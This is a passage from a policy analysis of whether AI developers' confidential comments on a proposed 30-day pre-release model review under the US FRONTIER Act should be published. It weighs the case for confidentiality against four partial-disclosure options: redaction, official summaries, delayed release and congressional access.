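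The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pushing for a committee to debate and amend it in September. On 16 September, Trahan and nine other members from both parties urged House leaders to act on AI, according to her office's announcement, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September.

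LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. No later vote is publicly known. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The case for keeping comments private

Officials need honest advice, and people often speak more carefully when they expect the public to hear them. A developer might privately admit that its safeguards are weak or that it cannot meet a proposed security rule. If its feedback were going to be published, its lawyers might cut both admissions, and officials would write a worse framework.

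Research on the US Federal Reserve gives this argument some support. In 1993 the Fed agreed to publish full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, found that officials then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, also found a benefit. Less experienced members became more cautious in debate but brought more data to the meetings. Publication might affect AI developers less, because companies usually have lawyers check written comments even when they send them privately.

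Confidentiality may also persuade companies to share information they could legally withhold. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to investigate safety problems at their plants. It gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the agency keep them private. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), an appeals court let the commission keep the reports from the public, partly to protect the agency's access to such information.

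The AI framework also depends on voluntary cooperation. If publishing comments led one large developer to withdraw, or to submit its models a week before launch instead of a month, testers could miss a serious danger. That might harm the public more than reading the comments would help it.

But nuclear companies, which can keep frank reports about faults private, also comment publicly on the commission's proposed rules. AI developers could do the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already published their general views on testing, and none is known to have threatened to withhold models if officials published its comments. The need for candour is therefore a good reason to keep admissions about a model's weaknesses private, but not objections to a 30-day review.

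### Four ways to publish part of a comment

Officials could disclose some of what developers told them. Suppose a developer wrote to ONCD in July to argue that the review should last 14 days instead of 30, because it planned to launch a model on 1 October, each week of delay would cost it $50 million, and the classified cyber benchmark took only four days to run.

| Form of disclosure | What the public would learn | What would stay protected |
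|---|---|---|
| Redacted comment | The developer's name, its request for 14 days and the general nature of its reasons | The launch date, the cost and the benchmark's running time |
| Official summary with responses | That a developer wanted 14 days, and why officials chose 30 | The developer's name and its figures |
| Publication after six months | The request, the launch date and the cost, but only in January | The benchmark's running time, for as long as it remained classified |
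| Access for congressional committees | Nothing directly, though a committee could report whether officials had considered the request properly | The whole comment |

Redaction works well in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, removed identifying details and put many in a public database. Thousands of people send reports, so readers can rarely guess who wrote one. Removing names would protect AI companies much less if only three had commented. Officials can also black out too much, as OSTP did with the 132 pages it gave Protect Democracy. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to justify redactions in the reports they publish, and officials could follow the same rule when they redact comments.

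Officials could publish a summary within weeks, with little security risk. Agencies already have to answer significant comments when they make binding rules. The summary would also explain why officials rejected the request, which the comment itself could not do. But readers would have to trust officials to describe the objection fairly. Officials could write that developers "broadly supported" the review and leave out that one wanted to halve it.

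Publishing after a delay protects commercial information well, because a launch date is no longer secret once the model is on sale, but it does little for people who have to make decisions now. Rothrock warned that late disclosure would be only "a historical record". When Rothrock requested records about the June export controls, the first agency to answer took 58 days to refuse faster processing. A six-month delay would have been too long for California's legislators, who voted within weeks of the framework's completion.

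Giving a congressional committee access would let elected representatives see even the classified details. FOIA's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, although a president can still claim executive privilege. The public would depend on the committee's willingness to ask hard questions, and members could not repeat classified details.

Officials could combine these methods by publishing a summary immediately, letting a committee compare it with the original comments, and releasing the comments once the models they mention are on sale. In the example, the public would learn within weeks that a developer had asked for 14 days and why officials had refused, and by January it would know which developer had asked. The benchmark's running time would stay secret. Any developer that has not promised secrecy could publish a redacted copy of its own comments without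 waiting for the government.
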